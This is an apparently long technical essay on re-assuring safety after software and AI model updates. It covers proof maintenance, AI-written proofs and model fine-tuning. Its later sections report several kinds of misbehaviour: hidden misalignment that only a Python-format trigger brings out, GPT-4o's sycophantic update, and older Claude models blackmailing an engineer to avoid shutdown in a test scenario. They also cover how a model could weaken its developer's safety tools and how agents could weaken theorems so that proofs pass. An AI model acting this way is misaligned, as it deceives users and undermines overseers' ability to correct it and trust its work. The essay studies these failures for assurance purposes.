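New evidence about the current version stops doubt from accumulating. If version ten passes 4,603 fresh demands, the team is back to about 1% doubt, regardless of the changes in between. This is feasible for a reactor protection system but impossible for a target of one failure per billion hours, so doubts keep adding up in the systems that can least tolerate them. The team can also compare version ten directly with the original, which replaces ten judgements of "no worse" with one, but that judgement is harder to make because the two versions differ more.

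### Proven-in-use credit for cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, lets a manufacturer claim "proven in use" credit for a component, so that its service record replaces some of the development evidence the standard would otherwise require. At ASIL D, the highest safety level, the manufacturer must show from this record, with 70% confidence, that the component has less than one relevant incident per billion hours. If there have been no incidents, this takes 1.2 billion hours of service, because a component with one incident per billion hours would have about a 30% chance (e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30) of running that long without any.

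A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year collect 1.2 billion hours in three years, so a car fleet can provide evidence that no laboratory could. However, that supports only 70% confidence, a much weaker standard than the 99% used for the reactor. Reaching 99% would take 4.6 billion hours, or eleven and a half years for the same fleet.

The credit applies to a component whose design and conditions of use are the same as before or very nearly so, and the manufacturer has to analyse any changes. In effect, the manufacturer decides yes or no whether the new version is no worse than the old one, whereas Littlewood and colleagues would ask how sure the manufacturer is. Whether earlier hours count matters a great deal for software. If a manufacturer updated a component every month and restarted the count each time, each version would collect about 33 million hours, less than 3% of what it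 needs.

Service records also depend on people reporting failures and recognising what they mean. A count of GM's airbag failures from the years before it assigned someone to investigate them would probably have been too low.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

A team can avoid some of these judgements by looking at individual tests. In the simplest form of test selection, a tool records which parts of the program each test runs. After a change, the team repeats the tests that ran a changed part and keeps the results of the others. If the program is deterministic, and the compiler, hardware, data and expected results are the same as before, the team can deduce that a test that runs no changed code will give the same result again. Somebody can check whether these conditions hold.

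Selection helps only when a change is fairly contained. Bun's move to Rust replaced the whole program, so every test had to run again.

When a change is contained, rerunning only the tests it affects can keep a statistical argument valid. Suppose the old version passed 4,603 representative demands, and only 300 of them ran code that has since changed. If the new version passes those 300, the team knows how it would do on all 4,603. The 99% bound then applies to the new version as it did to the old one, and the team doesn't have to estimate whether the new version is "no worse". This doesn't work if programmers made the change in response to those same demands, for example to fix a failure they revealed, because the demands are then no longer a fair sample and the team needs new ones.

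Something similar is possible for whole components. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for a system from separate tests of its parts:

*p* ≤ ln(1/*α*) / *N*

Here 1 − *α* is the confidence level. To find *N*, one lists every combination of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, adds up the failure-free tests for each combination, and takes the smallest total. The bound doesn't assume that components fail independently.

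A system of three differently programmed components that vote fails only if at least two of them fail. If each has passed 4,605 tests, the smallest total for any two components is 9,210, and the upper bound on the system's failure probability at 99% confidence is 4.605/9,210 = 0.0005. If the manufacturer replaces one component, the old one's tests no longer count, so the smallest total drops to 4,605 and the bound doubles to 0.001. The evidence about the other two components supports this bound even before anyone tests the new one.

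Both calculations assume that the unchanged parts still behave as they did before. A record of which code each test ran doesn't establish that. The infusion pump's alarm test may not run any of the new wireless software, but if that software keeps the processor busy, the alarm can still sound too late.

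## Keeping proofs valid as the software changes

A proof can cover every input to a program, including those that nobody tested. The infusion pump's manufacturer could therefore prove that the dosing routine never commands the motor to deliver more than the nurse has set. But the proof, like a test report, is about one version of the routine.

Old proofs have an advantage over old test reports because a computer can check whether they still apply. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. If engineers run it on the new code, it either accepts the old proof or stops at a step that no longer works, so nobody has to estimate how likely the new version is to be "no worse" than the old one.

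### What an edit does to a proof

Some verification tools search for a proof automatically, with hints from the engineer, and repeat the search after each edit. In proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), an engineer usually writes a script of proof steps, which the assistant replays. If the replay fails, the new code may be wrong, the specification may no longer describe what people want, or the code may be fine but the script depended on how the old code was written.

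The last of these is common. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote small Lean programs without changing their behaviour and re-checked the old proofs. One rewrite moved the body of a function into a new helper function, which the original function called. After structural rewrites like this, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked on average. Nearly all the human-written proofs began by replacing the function's name with its definition, and after the move that step produced only a call to the helper. Proofs by specialised AI models worked more often, 13% to 27% of the time.

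Most of the failures in the human-written proofs were trivial. Changing one name in the proof fixed 51 of the 54 failures that Mandiga and Li considered eligible for such a repair. The programs had a median length of one line, so we can infer little about an operating system from this repair rate. Still, it shows that a failed proof is weak evidence that the program is wrong.

Proofs made of separate rely/guarantee contracts break less, for the same reason modular safety cases do. Suppose the pump's dosing routine calls a function *limit*, whose contract is that for any non-negative rate *r* it returns a number between 0 and *r*. The proof about the dosing routine uses only this contract, so even if a programmer rewrites *limit* completely, the team only has to prove that the new body meets the contract.

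Here, though, a machine enforces the contracts. A proof assistant would reject a proof about the dosing routine that relied on a fact missing from the contract of *limit*. It checks only properties that the formal model includes, so it would not reveal that the new *limit* drains the battery faster.

### Using the old version as the specification

Many programs have no formal specification to check against. For these, *Regression Verification* (Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman, 2009) proposes that engineers prove the new version gives the same output as the old one for the same input, except where they intended a difference. Unedited functions appear in both versions, so a verification tool can treat each one as a black box that returns equal results for equal inputs. The amount of work therefore depends mostly on the size of the change.

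For example, let the old pump cap the rate at 100 millilitres an hour:

old(*r*) = min(*r*, 100)

The new version adds a mode for children with a cap of 20:

new(*r*, *m*) = min(*r*, *L*(*m*)), where *L*(adult) = 100 and *L*(child) = 20

Substituting *L*(adult) = 100 shows that new(*r*, adult) = old(*r*) for every *r*. Anything the team has proved about the old output, such as old(*r*) ≤ *r*, is therefore also true of the new output in adult mode. The output in child mode differs intentionally, so the team needs a new proof that min(*r*, 20) ≤ *r*.

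Equality is transitive, unlike the "substantial equivalence" of hip implants. If ten updates in a row each leave the output exactly the same, the tenth computes exactly what the original did. But the new version also inherits every fault of the old one. In its basic form, the method compares outputs only when both versions finish, so a new version that hangs forever would pass. It also doesn't check timing, which matters for an alarm.

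Mandiga and Li's experiment suggests how useful this could be. They kept a rewritten program only if Lean could prove it equal to the original, using a fixed list of automatic methods. When the rewrite created a helper function, Lean proved the two programs equal 99.4% of the time, though only 2.2% of the human-written correctness proofs still worked. An engineer could therefore keep the old program and its proof, and deduce that the new program is correct because it is equal to the old one, without repairing the broken proof. The automatic methods did worse when the rewrite swapped the two sides of an operation such as addition, proving equality in 50 of 122 attempts. Almost all the failures were recursive programs, which often need a proof by induction.

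The team does not always need equality. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019), in *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, use refinement, in which every step the new model can take must correspond to a step the old one could take. They prove that safety invariants, conditions that must hold at every moment, carry over from the old model to the new. They use this to develop a very abstract model of a mobile robot into one with path planning and emergency braking. Refinement suits claims that something never happens, such as a drug pump never giving an overdose. A pump that delivers no drug also satisfies that claim, so the claim that patients receive their medicine must be checked separately.

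### What changes cost seL4

The longest record of maintaining a large proof comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes proofs covering its C code, its compiled binary and its enforcement of access rights. The first proof, finished in 2009, showed that about 8,700 lines of C behave as the specification requires. It took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and research.

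The kernel changed while the proof was under way, so the team could report what re-verification had cost:

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations with no visible effect | Small | Low, roughly proportional to the change |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of existing code modified, another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the proof effort so far |
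| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

The last change, which involved reply capabilities, took little code but a lot of proof work. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something, and a reply capability is a single-use token that the kernel creates when a program receives a message. Creating and deleting capabilities was safe only under many conditions, and the kernel now had to meet them while handling a message. Some of the conditions did not hold then, so the team had to prove special cases or change the invariants.

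Because of invariants, updating a proof can take far more work than the size of the change suggests. The seL4 proof had more than 150 invariants, and every kernel operation had to preserve them. In a kernel with 50 operations (an invented number), editing one operation could mean re-checking every invariant for that operation. Changing one invariant would mean re-checking all 50 operations, including those whose code is unchanged.

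The team therefore ran into the problem Cassano and colleagues describe, that a small edit can have distant effects. In a proof, though, those effects appear as failed steps before the product ships, so finding them doesn't depend on someone having enough experience to suspect them.

seL4's developers have kept updating and extending the proofs ever since. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, call change inevitable and say that changing the proofs is an additional cost. One common reason for change has disappeared, however. seL4 says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, so the developers don't have to fix such bugs or re-verify the fixes.

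### Proofs that run with every change

Amazon wanted proofs that developers without training in verification would hardly notice. Its s2n library implements TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, and programmers change it often. A team proved that parts of the library match their specifications, including HMAC, which detects altered messages. From November 2016 the proofs ran automatically with every proposed change, alongside the ordinary tests. By the time the team published its results in 2018, the proofs had run 956 times and needed three manual updates, which the team completed before the code reviews ended.

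The proof has layers that change at different speeds. The official HMAC standard had been updated once since 2002, and the update didn't change what the function does, so the hand-written proof that HMAC is secure almost never has to run again. The code changes often, but an automatic tool proves that it matches the specification. Edits inside a function usually don't require changes to the proof, but adding a function argument does. The team also inserts mistakes into the code on purpose to check that the proof then fails.

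Three updates in 956 runs understates how often proofs need updating when the code they cover changes, because many of those runs followed changes to other code. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) gives a figure for a larger cryptographic library, where every change must pass all the proofs. In 2023 the proofs needed around 16 fixes for 616 proposed changes, or about 2.6%. A full run of the proofs took 30 minutes.

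Facebook chose much broader coverage and a weaker guarantee. In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) gives that name to formal reasoning that keeps up with a changing codebase by working incrementally, as developers do. Facebook's tool Infer computes an approximate contract for each function and uses it wherever other code calls that function. Infer can therefore analyze a change without reanalyzing the whole program, and takes about 15 minutes on average.

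Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) report in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that when Infer ran overnight and its developers assigned the bug reports to programmers, almost nobody fixed anything. When the same analysis commented on a change during code review, programmers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. At that point they already had the code in mind, and they had usually just introduced the problem. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, O'Hearn considers perhaps the largest lesson to be that formal methods should adapt to programmers, as well as the reverse.

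Infer finds bugs but does not prove their absence. When Facebook's engineers needed help with concurrent code, Infer's developers gave up on proving the absence of data races to deliver a useful tool sooner. A safety case could cite Infer's reports as evidence that a system's developers look for certain faults, but not as proof that those faults are absent.

The results also have to go into the safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes a plugin that rebuilds part of a GSN argument whenever a specification or a verification result changes.

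### The objection of 1979

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result, but proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They also pointed out that people constantly modify real programs and that a tiny modification can completely alter what a program does, so they saw no reason why verifying the modified program should be easier than verifying the original.

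On this last point, the evidence contradicts De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. Even the two worst changes to seL4 took 17% and 32% of the earlier proof effort, and local changes took far less. Most changes to Amazon's libraries needed no work on the proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, as reply capabilities show, but building a proof from contracts and invariants usually limits how much of it the team has to redo.

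The record is also a favourable sample. Projects that abandoned their proofs are less likely to publish maintenance figures. seL4's verified code is about 10,000 lines, and its designers wrote the kernel with verification in mind. The s2n team chose functions with stable specifications. These projects also keep their proofs up to date partly by limiting what they verify. seL4, for example, has unverified configurations, some of them for multicore processors. The objection is therefore still a reasonable prediction about large, quickly changing programs.

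The argument about readers has held up less well. A proof assistant checks the steps, so people only have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it. They also have to trust the checker, but many projects use the same one, so they would all benefit if somebody found a fault in it.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, most of the cost of a proof was experts' time. In October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich reported in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they had verified xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days with the help of AI agents. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for every line of the kernel. No one would have written that much proof by hand for a kernel of this size. It covers several processor cores running concurrently, interrupts and power failures, and the work uncovered 11 bugs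 in the kernel. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is rough, because the kernels and the theorems differ and the seL4 team had to develop many of its methods first.

AI has also become very good at proving theorems that people have already stated. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested a general coding agent on the core of Iris, a logic for programs that share memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas, and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries, with up to 30 attempts at each. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of easier collections. Iris has been public since 2015, so the model may have seen many of the original proofs in training.

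On other collections, systems still fail often:

- *seL4 theorems.* *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of 51.67%, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6%. The samples may differ, so this is not necessarily progress from one to the other.
- *Hard lemmas about C programs and the Linux kernel.* Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, raised the success rate from 47% to 60% on 280 lemmas, at about half the cost. Their agent keeps the part of a proof that works and rewrites only what comes after it. Nobody knows whether all 280 lemmas are provable.

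Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment for maintenance in *VerusWeave*. They removed pieces from existing proofs about concurrent Rust programs and gave agents 20 minutes to fill the gaps. The agents repaired 75% to 85% of the single gaps, but only 29% to 47% of modules in which every selected piece was missing at once. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one, but much of the drop may simply come from having more gaps to fill. A module had about four gaps, so an agent with an independent 80% chance of closing each one would complete 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of such modules. More time or a stronger model could therefore greatly improve the results for modules.

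In that experiment the program stayed the same, but in real maintenance the proof breaks because somebody changed the program. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) is closer to real maintenance. It describes an agent that fixes defects in a compiler and updates the correctness proofs when a fix affects verified code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have also moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, which would once have been a daunting job. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes two agent-built systems, a verified garbage collector and a verified version of TLS 1.3 with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. So a team might eventually discard a broken proof and generate a new one instead of repairing it.

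But AI has also sped up programming. Claude moved Bun to Rust at about 48,700 lines a day, roughly 750 times the rate of the xv6 verification, which covered about 65 lines of kernel code a day. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because the Bun project translated existing code while the xv6 project built a verification framework from scratch, and re-verifying an edit should be much quicker than a first proof. Even so, easier proofs don't guarantee that verification will catch up with programming.

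### Proving the right theorem

In the experiments by Kan and colleagues, Afonso and colleagues, and Ribeiro and colleagues, the agents received the theorem and were not allowed to change it. Without such a rule, an agent could make a failing proof succeed by weakening the claim. Suppose an update to the pump breaks the proof that the output never exceeds the rate *r* the nurse set. An agent, or a hurried engineer, could replace "output ≤ *r*" with "output ≤ 100". The proof would then pass, but the pump could deliver 100 when the nurse had set the rate to 5.

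Ribeiro and colleagues use a separate checker to reject solutions that alter the code or the specification, add an axiom or assume what the agent had to prove. An assessor can apply the same rule to a new version of a product. If the specification, definitions and assumptions are unchanged and the checker accepts the proof, the assessor doesn't need to read the proof, but should closely read any change to those three, even a single line among thousands.

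An unchanged specification can also be too weak from the start. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of the listed error messages in response. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this, so they ran the kernel in an emulator to check that it does produce output. The theorem also doesn't cover whether one process can leak data to another. Agents wrote most of the proof, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to design much of the specification, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

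seL4's developers likewise keep testing the verified code. Some of the tests check whether the specification describes what the developers actually intended, which no proof against that specification could establish.

### What lies outside the proof

A proof about software starts from assumptions about everything the software runs on. According to the project's figures, the verified code has had no functional-correctness defects, but developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code, and in the assumptions about hardware and the compiler.

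Pedro Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern in their 2017 paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The programmers had proved their own part correct but were wrong about how its surroundings behaved.

A detailed hardware model helps, but it can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the model published by RISC-V International, the body responsible for the RISC-V processor design, and found a bug in the model. A model can also omit some properties. The AWS proofs in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* do not cover side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, from which an attacker can learn a secret, and they cover only fixed sizes of input.

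The A320 recall may involve an assumption of this kind. An ordinary proof about a program assumes that the computer's memory holds what the program last wrote there. If Daniels is right about software version L104, a flipped bit made that assumption false, and a proof that the new function computed the right result would have been correct but would not have covered the fault. Engineers would have had to include flipped bits in the model and prove that the elevator stays in place despite them.

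Correct components don't guarantee a safe system. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan writes that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability", because each part may behave exactly as proven while the whole remains unpredictable. For example, engineers could have proved that GM's software switched the airbags off whenever the key left "run", and as far as anyone knows, it did. The proof would have stayed valid through every change to the ignition switch, because none of those changes altered the software.

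## Re-assuring a system after its trained model is updated

Proofs and tests of ordinary software can remain valid after a change because programmers divide the software into parts. If the pump's *limit* function still meets its contract after an edit, nobody has to recheck the code that calls it. A trained model has no such parts. A language model, for example, is one large formula whose output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model's answers resemble given examples or earn high scores.

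### Why training on one task affects others

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better code, and let *L* measure how far its code is from the examples. One training step moves the weights *θ* a little way in the direction that reduces *L* fastest:

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *η* is a small number, and the gradient ∇*L* lists how strongly each weight affects *L*. Now let *g* be some other behaviour, such as how often the model agrees with a user who is wrong. To a first approximation, the same step changes it by

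*g*(*θ*′) − *g*(*θ*) ≈ −*η* ∇*g*(*θ*) · ∇*L*(*θ*)

This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them that way.

Test selection repeats only the tests that ran a changed part of the program. This doesn't help after a model update, because every answer from the model uses changed weights, so it would select every test. LoRA, a training method that needs less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, but every answer depends on the extra weights too. The team can reuse its old test questions, but the old answers are evidence only about the old model.

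The formula doesn't say how big the side effects are, and they could be negligible. That is a matter for experiment.

### Models trained to write insecure code

In the best-known experiment, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave this way.

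The rate depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% figure is fairer because those questions weren't picked for their answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found one that was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many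 characters from its original training text, and training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, who also behave badly on other subjects.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on both secure and insecure code and compared the two versions of each. Only two models were reliably worse after training on insecure code, though three more were worse in one of two training runs. They also found that the models learned the task before they got worse. One version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no measurable harm by then. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early.

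That is encouraging, but both of the reliably affected models had more than 200 billion weights, and safety matters most in large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. To stop at the right moment, a developer also has to test the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects at many points during training, and reuse was supposed to avoid such broad reassessment.

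The measurements are open to doubt. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in this field, describes models trained on harmless material, such as aesthetic preferences. By the usual criteria, 5.9% of their coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with malicious code. Either harmless training also has side effects, or the criteria count answers that aren't dangerous. Neither explanation gives an assessor grounds for reusing old results.

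### A clean test after a repair

Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. A developer might reasonably add that result to the safety case and consider the problem resolved.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show why that could be a mistake. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the resulting models twice, the second time with an instruction to format every answer as a piece of Python text:

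| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a *fishing* trip. The usual repair didn't fully work either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. (This isn't a direct test of Wang and colleagues' repair, which used secure code.)

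By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, passing a standard test is almost no evidence against this kind of fault, because a model with the fault would also pass. The assessor needs to know what was in the training data to test the model with prompts that resemble it.

Inspecting a model's internal features may reveal problems that tests of its answers miss. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw more activity in the feature for dubious characters, though the model's answers still scored 0% for misalignment. But they knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which an assessor of a new version may not.

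### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These experiments used deliberately bad data, but an ordinary product update to GPT-4o in April 2025 also had an unintended side effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made ChatGPT sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

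The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The power and alarm teams' arguments about the infusion pump failed in a similar way when combined.

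The checks before release went as follows:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good | None of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | People may like an answer because it flatters them |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
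| Safety evaluations | Did not block the launch | They dealt mostly with malicious users |

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As with the A320, it was safe to return to the old version before anyone fully understood the fault.

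OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when it can't measure them precisely. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A practical reading of this is that nobody can tell from the size of an update which behaviours need testing. Taken literally, it would end incremental assurance for chatbots, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

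### Whether good training spreads as well

If the effects of bad training spread so easily beyond the training examples, the effects of good training might too. A developer could then fix a whole class of faults by correcting a few examples, but the evidence for this is mixed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on a fault in older Claude models, which sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer when threatened with shutdown in a fictional scenario. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced this misbehaviour to about zero on one test, even though the model in the test had to act for itself. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits.

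Some training affects behaviour beyond the training examples and some doesn't, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will. An assessor should therefore be sceptical both of claims that an update has only narrow effects and of claims that it generalises. A developer who says that an update affects only coding has to show that other behaviour is unchanged, and one who says that it fixes deception has to show this in situations unlike the training examples.

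### Tying claims to measurements

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to keep up with such changes in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes it, their system links claims in the safety case to live measurements called safety performance indicators, and partly automates revising the case. For example, the claim "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" could depend on the model's score in a set of hacking exercises. If a new version scores above a preset limit, software flags the claim for review, so the developer doesn't have to judge beforehand whether the update was minor.

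A similar idea works well in systems with a precise mathematical model. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes an underwater vehicle that changes its own speed and switches its sensors on and off. In every 10 metres, it should take at least 20 accurate measurements while its sensors use no more than 120 joules. When a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new configuration, verifies it and adds the result to the assurance case without human help. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

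Language models have no such formula to recalculate, so most indicators will be noisy test scores. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update, partly on the grounds that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant degradation from the previous version. Suppose the old version misbehaves on 1% of prompts and the new one on 2%, and the developer tries 500 prompts on each. The expected counts are 5 and 10, and a standard significance test would miss the difference about three times in four. Developers should instead have to show that any increase is smaller than a stated margin, which takes far more prompts. They should also compare each version with a fixed earlier one, or small losses could build up, as they could across the series of earlier devices that led to DePuy's hip.

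Indicators also cover only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's release checks included no indicator for sycophancy, so a dynamic safety case built on those checks would have shown no problem at any point.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for frontier AI for arguing mainly from tests at the time of deployment, so that a system counts as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. In aviation, the argument also rests on decisions made throughout the design. The criticism suggests a partial remedy, which is to include design decisions in the safety case for an AI system too. For GPT-4o, the safety case would include a claim such as "the main reward signal keeps sycophancy in check", with a trace link to the list of rewards. Adding the thumbs-up reward would then have put that claim in doubt before anyone ran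 a test.

Many companies build products on a supplier's model, which the supplier may update without telling them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that these companies can't assume the configuration they assured will stay the same. It also lists practical obstacles to dynamic safety cases, including too much incoming data and a lack of common standards.

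### What sets off a new assessment

Leading developers have frameworks for when they will retest a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its October 2024 version, required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last model to have had one, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Many small gains would therefore eventually trigger a new assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covered every new frontier model and smaller updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Developers revise these documents often, so an assessor should check which version is in force.

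Google DeepMind leaves a safety margin by setting alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the dangerous level either. This assumption is sensible if capabilities grow at a predictable pace, but the thresholds don't protect against a sudden jump between tests.

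The review looked at DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The reviewers note that some of these abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to build abilities that would invalidate the safety case. They want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also describe how a model now in use might weaken the company's safety tools, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and how a later model could exploit the weakness. The later model's safety case would then depend on what the earlier one had done.

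All these triggers measure capability. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering without necessarily making it more capable, so none of them would have caught it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends combining four activities: reviews at fixed dates, continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to break the system, and reassessment after specified events. It does not require developers to rerun every test continuously, but it treats each repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence, which fits what Dubiński and colleagues found.

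People may not be able to finish reviewing one update before the next arrives. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months. At GPT-4o's rate of five major updates a year, a new version would arrive every 2.4 months on average.

### Reusing a proof about a neural network

Formal methods can avoid the noise of testing by proving that a property holds for every input in a range. For a small neural network, the property might be that the network never advises holding course when another aircraft is approaching and within a given distance.

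Many networks consist of simple units called ReLUs, each of which outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger. Once we know which of the two each unit outputs, the network is a linear formula and the property is easy to check. But ACAS Xu, a well-known test network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, has 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Verification programs first try to prove the property for all combinations at once, using rough bounds. Where that fails, they split the problem into cases and try again, which produces a tree of cases.

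After an update, the old tree is often still a good guide to which splits are useful. The tool in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Shubham Ugare and colleagues, 2023) starts from that tree, drops splits that achieved little and checks the remaining cases on the new network. On average, it was 3.8 times as fast as starting from scratch for ACAS Xu and 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers. The result is a complete proof about the new network, so nobody has to assume that the update was harmless. However, the updates in the experiments were slight, such as rounding the weights to save memory.

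A related method proves that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than *ε* on the inputs of interest. If the old output was always at most *c* − *ε* on those inputs, then the new output is at most *c*. This is regression verification with a tolerance. Unlike a proof of exact equality, it allows differences to add up over successive updates.

Verification tools can handle larger networks when the property is easier to prove. Their annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the task was to show that tiny changes to particular pictures don't alter the answer. The larger of the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found reliably affected has 671 billion weights, nearly 5,000 times as many. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods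 are even for more modest software.

A proof needs a precise property, and nobody has a formula for flattery. This may be a worse obstacle than size, which faster computers and better algorithms could make easier to handle. A developer could prove something about the score that another model gives for flattery, but the proof would be useful only to the extent that the score measures flattery accurately.

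### A verified limit around an unverified model

A developer can also leave the model unverified and prove something about a small program that stands between it and the world. Suppose the manufacturer adds an AI model that suggests a rate for the infusion pump, and ordinary code then applies the nurse's setting *r* as a ceiling:

output = min(model(*x*), *r*)

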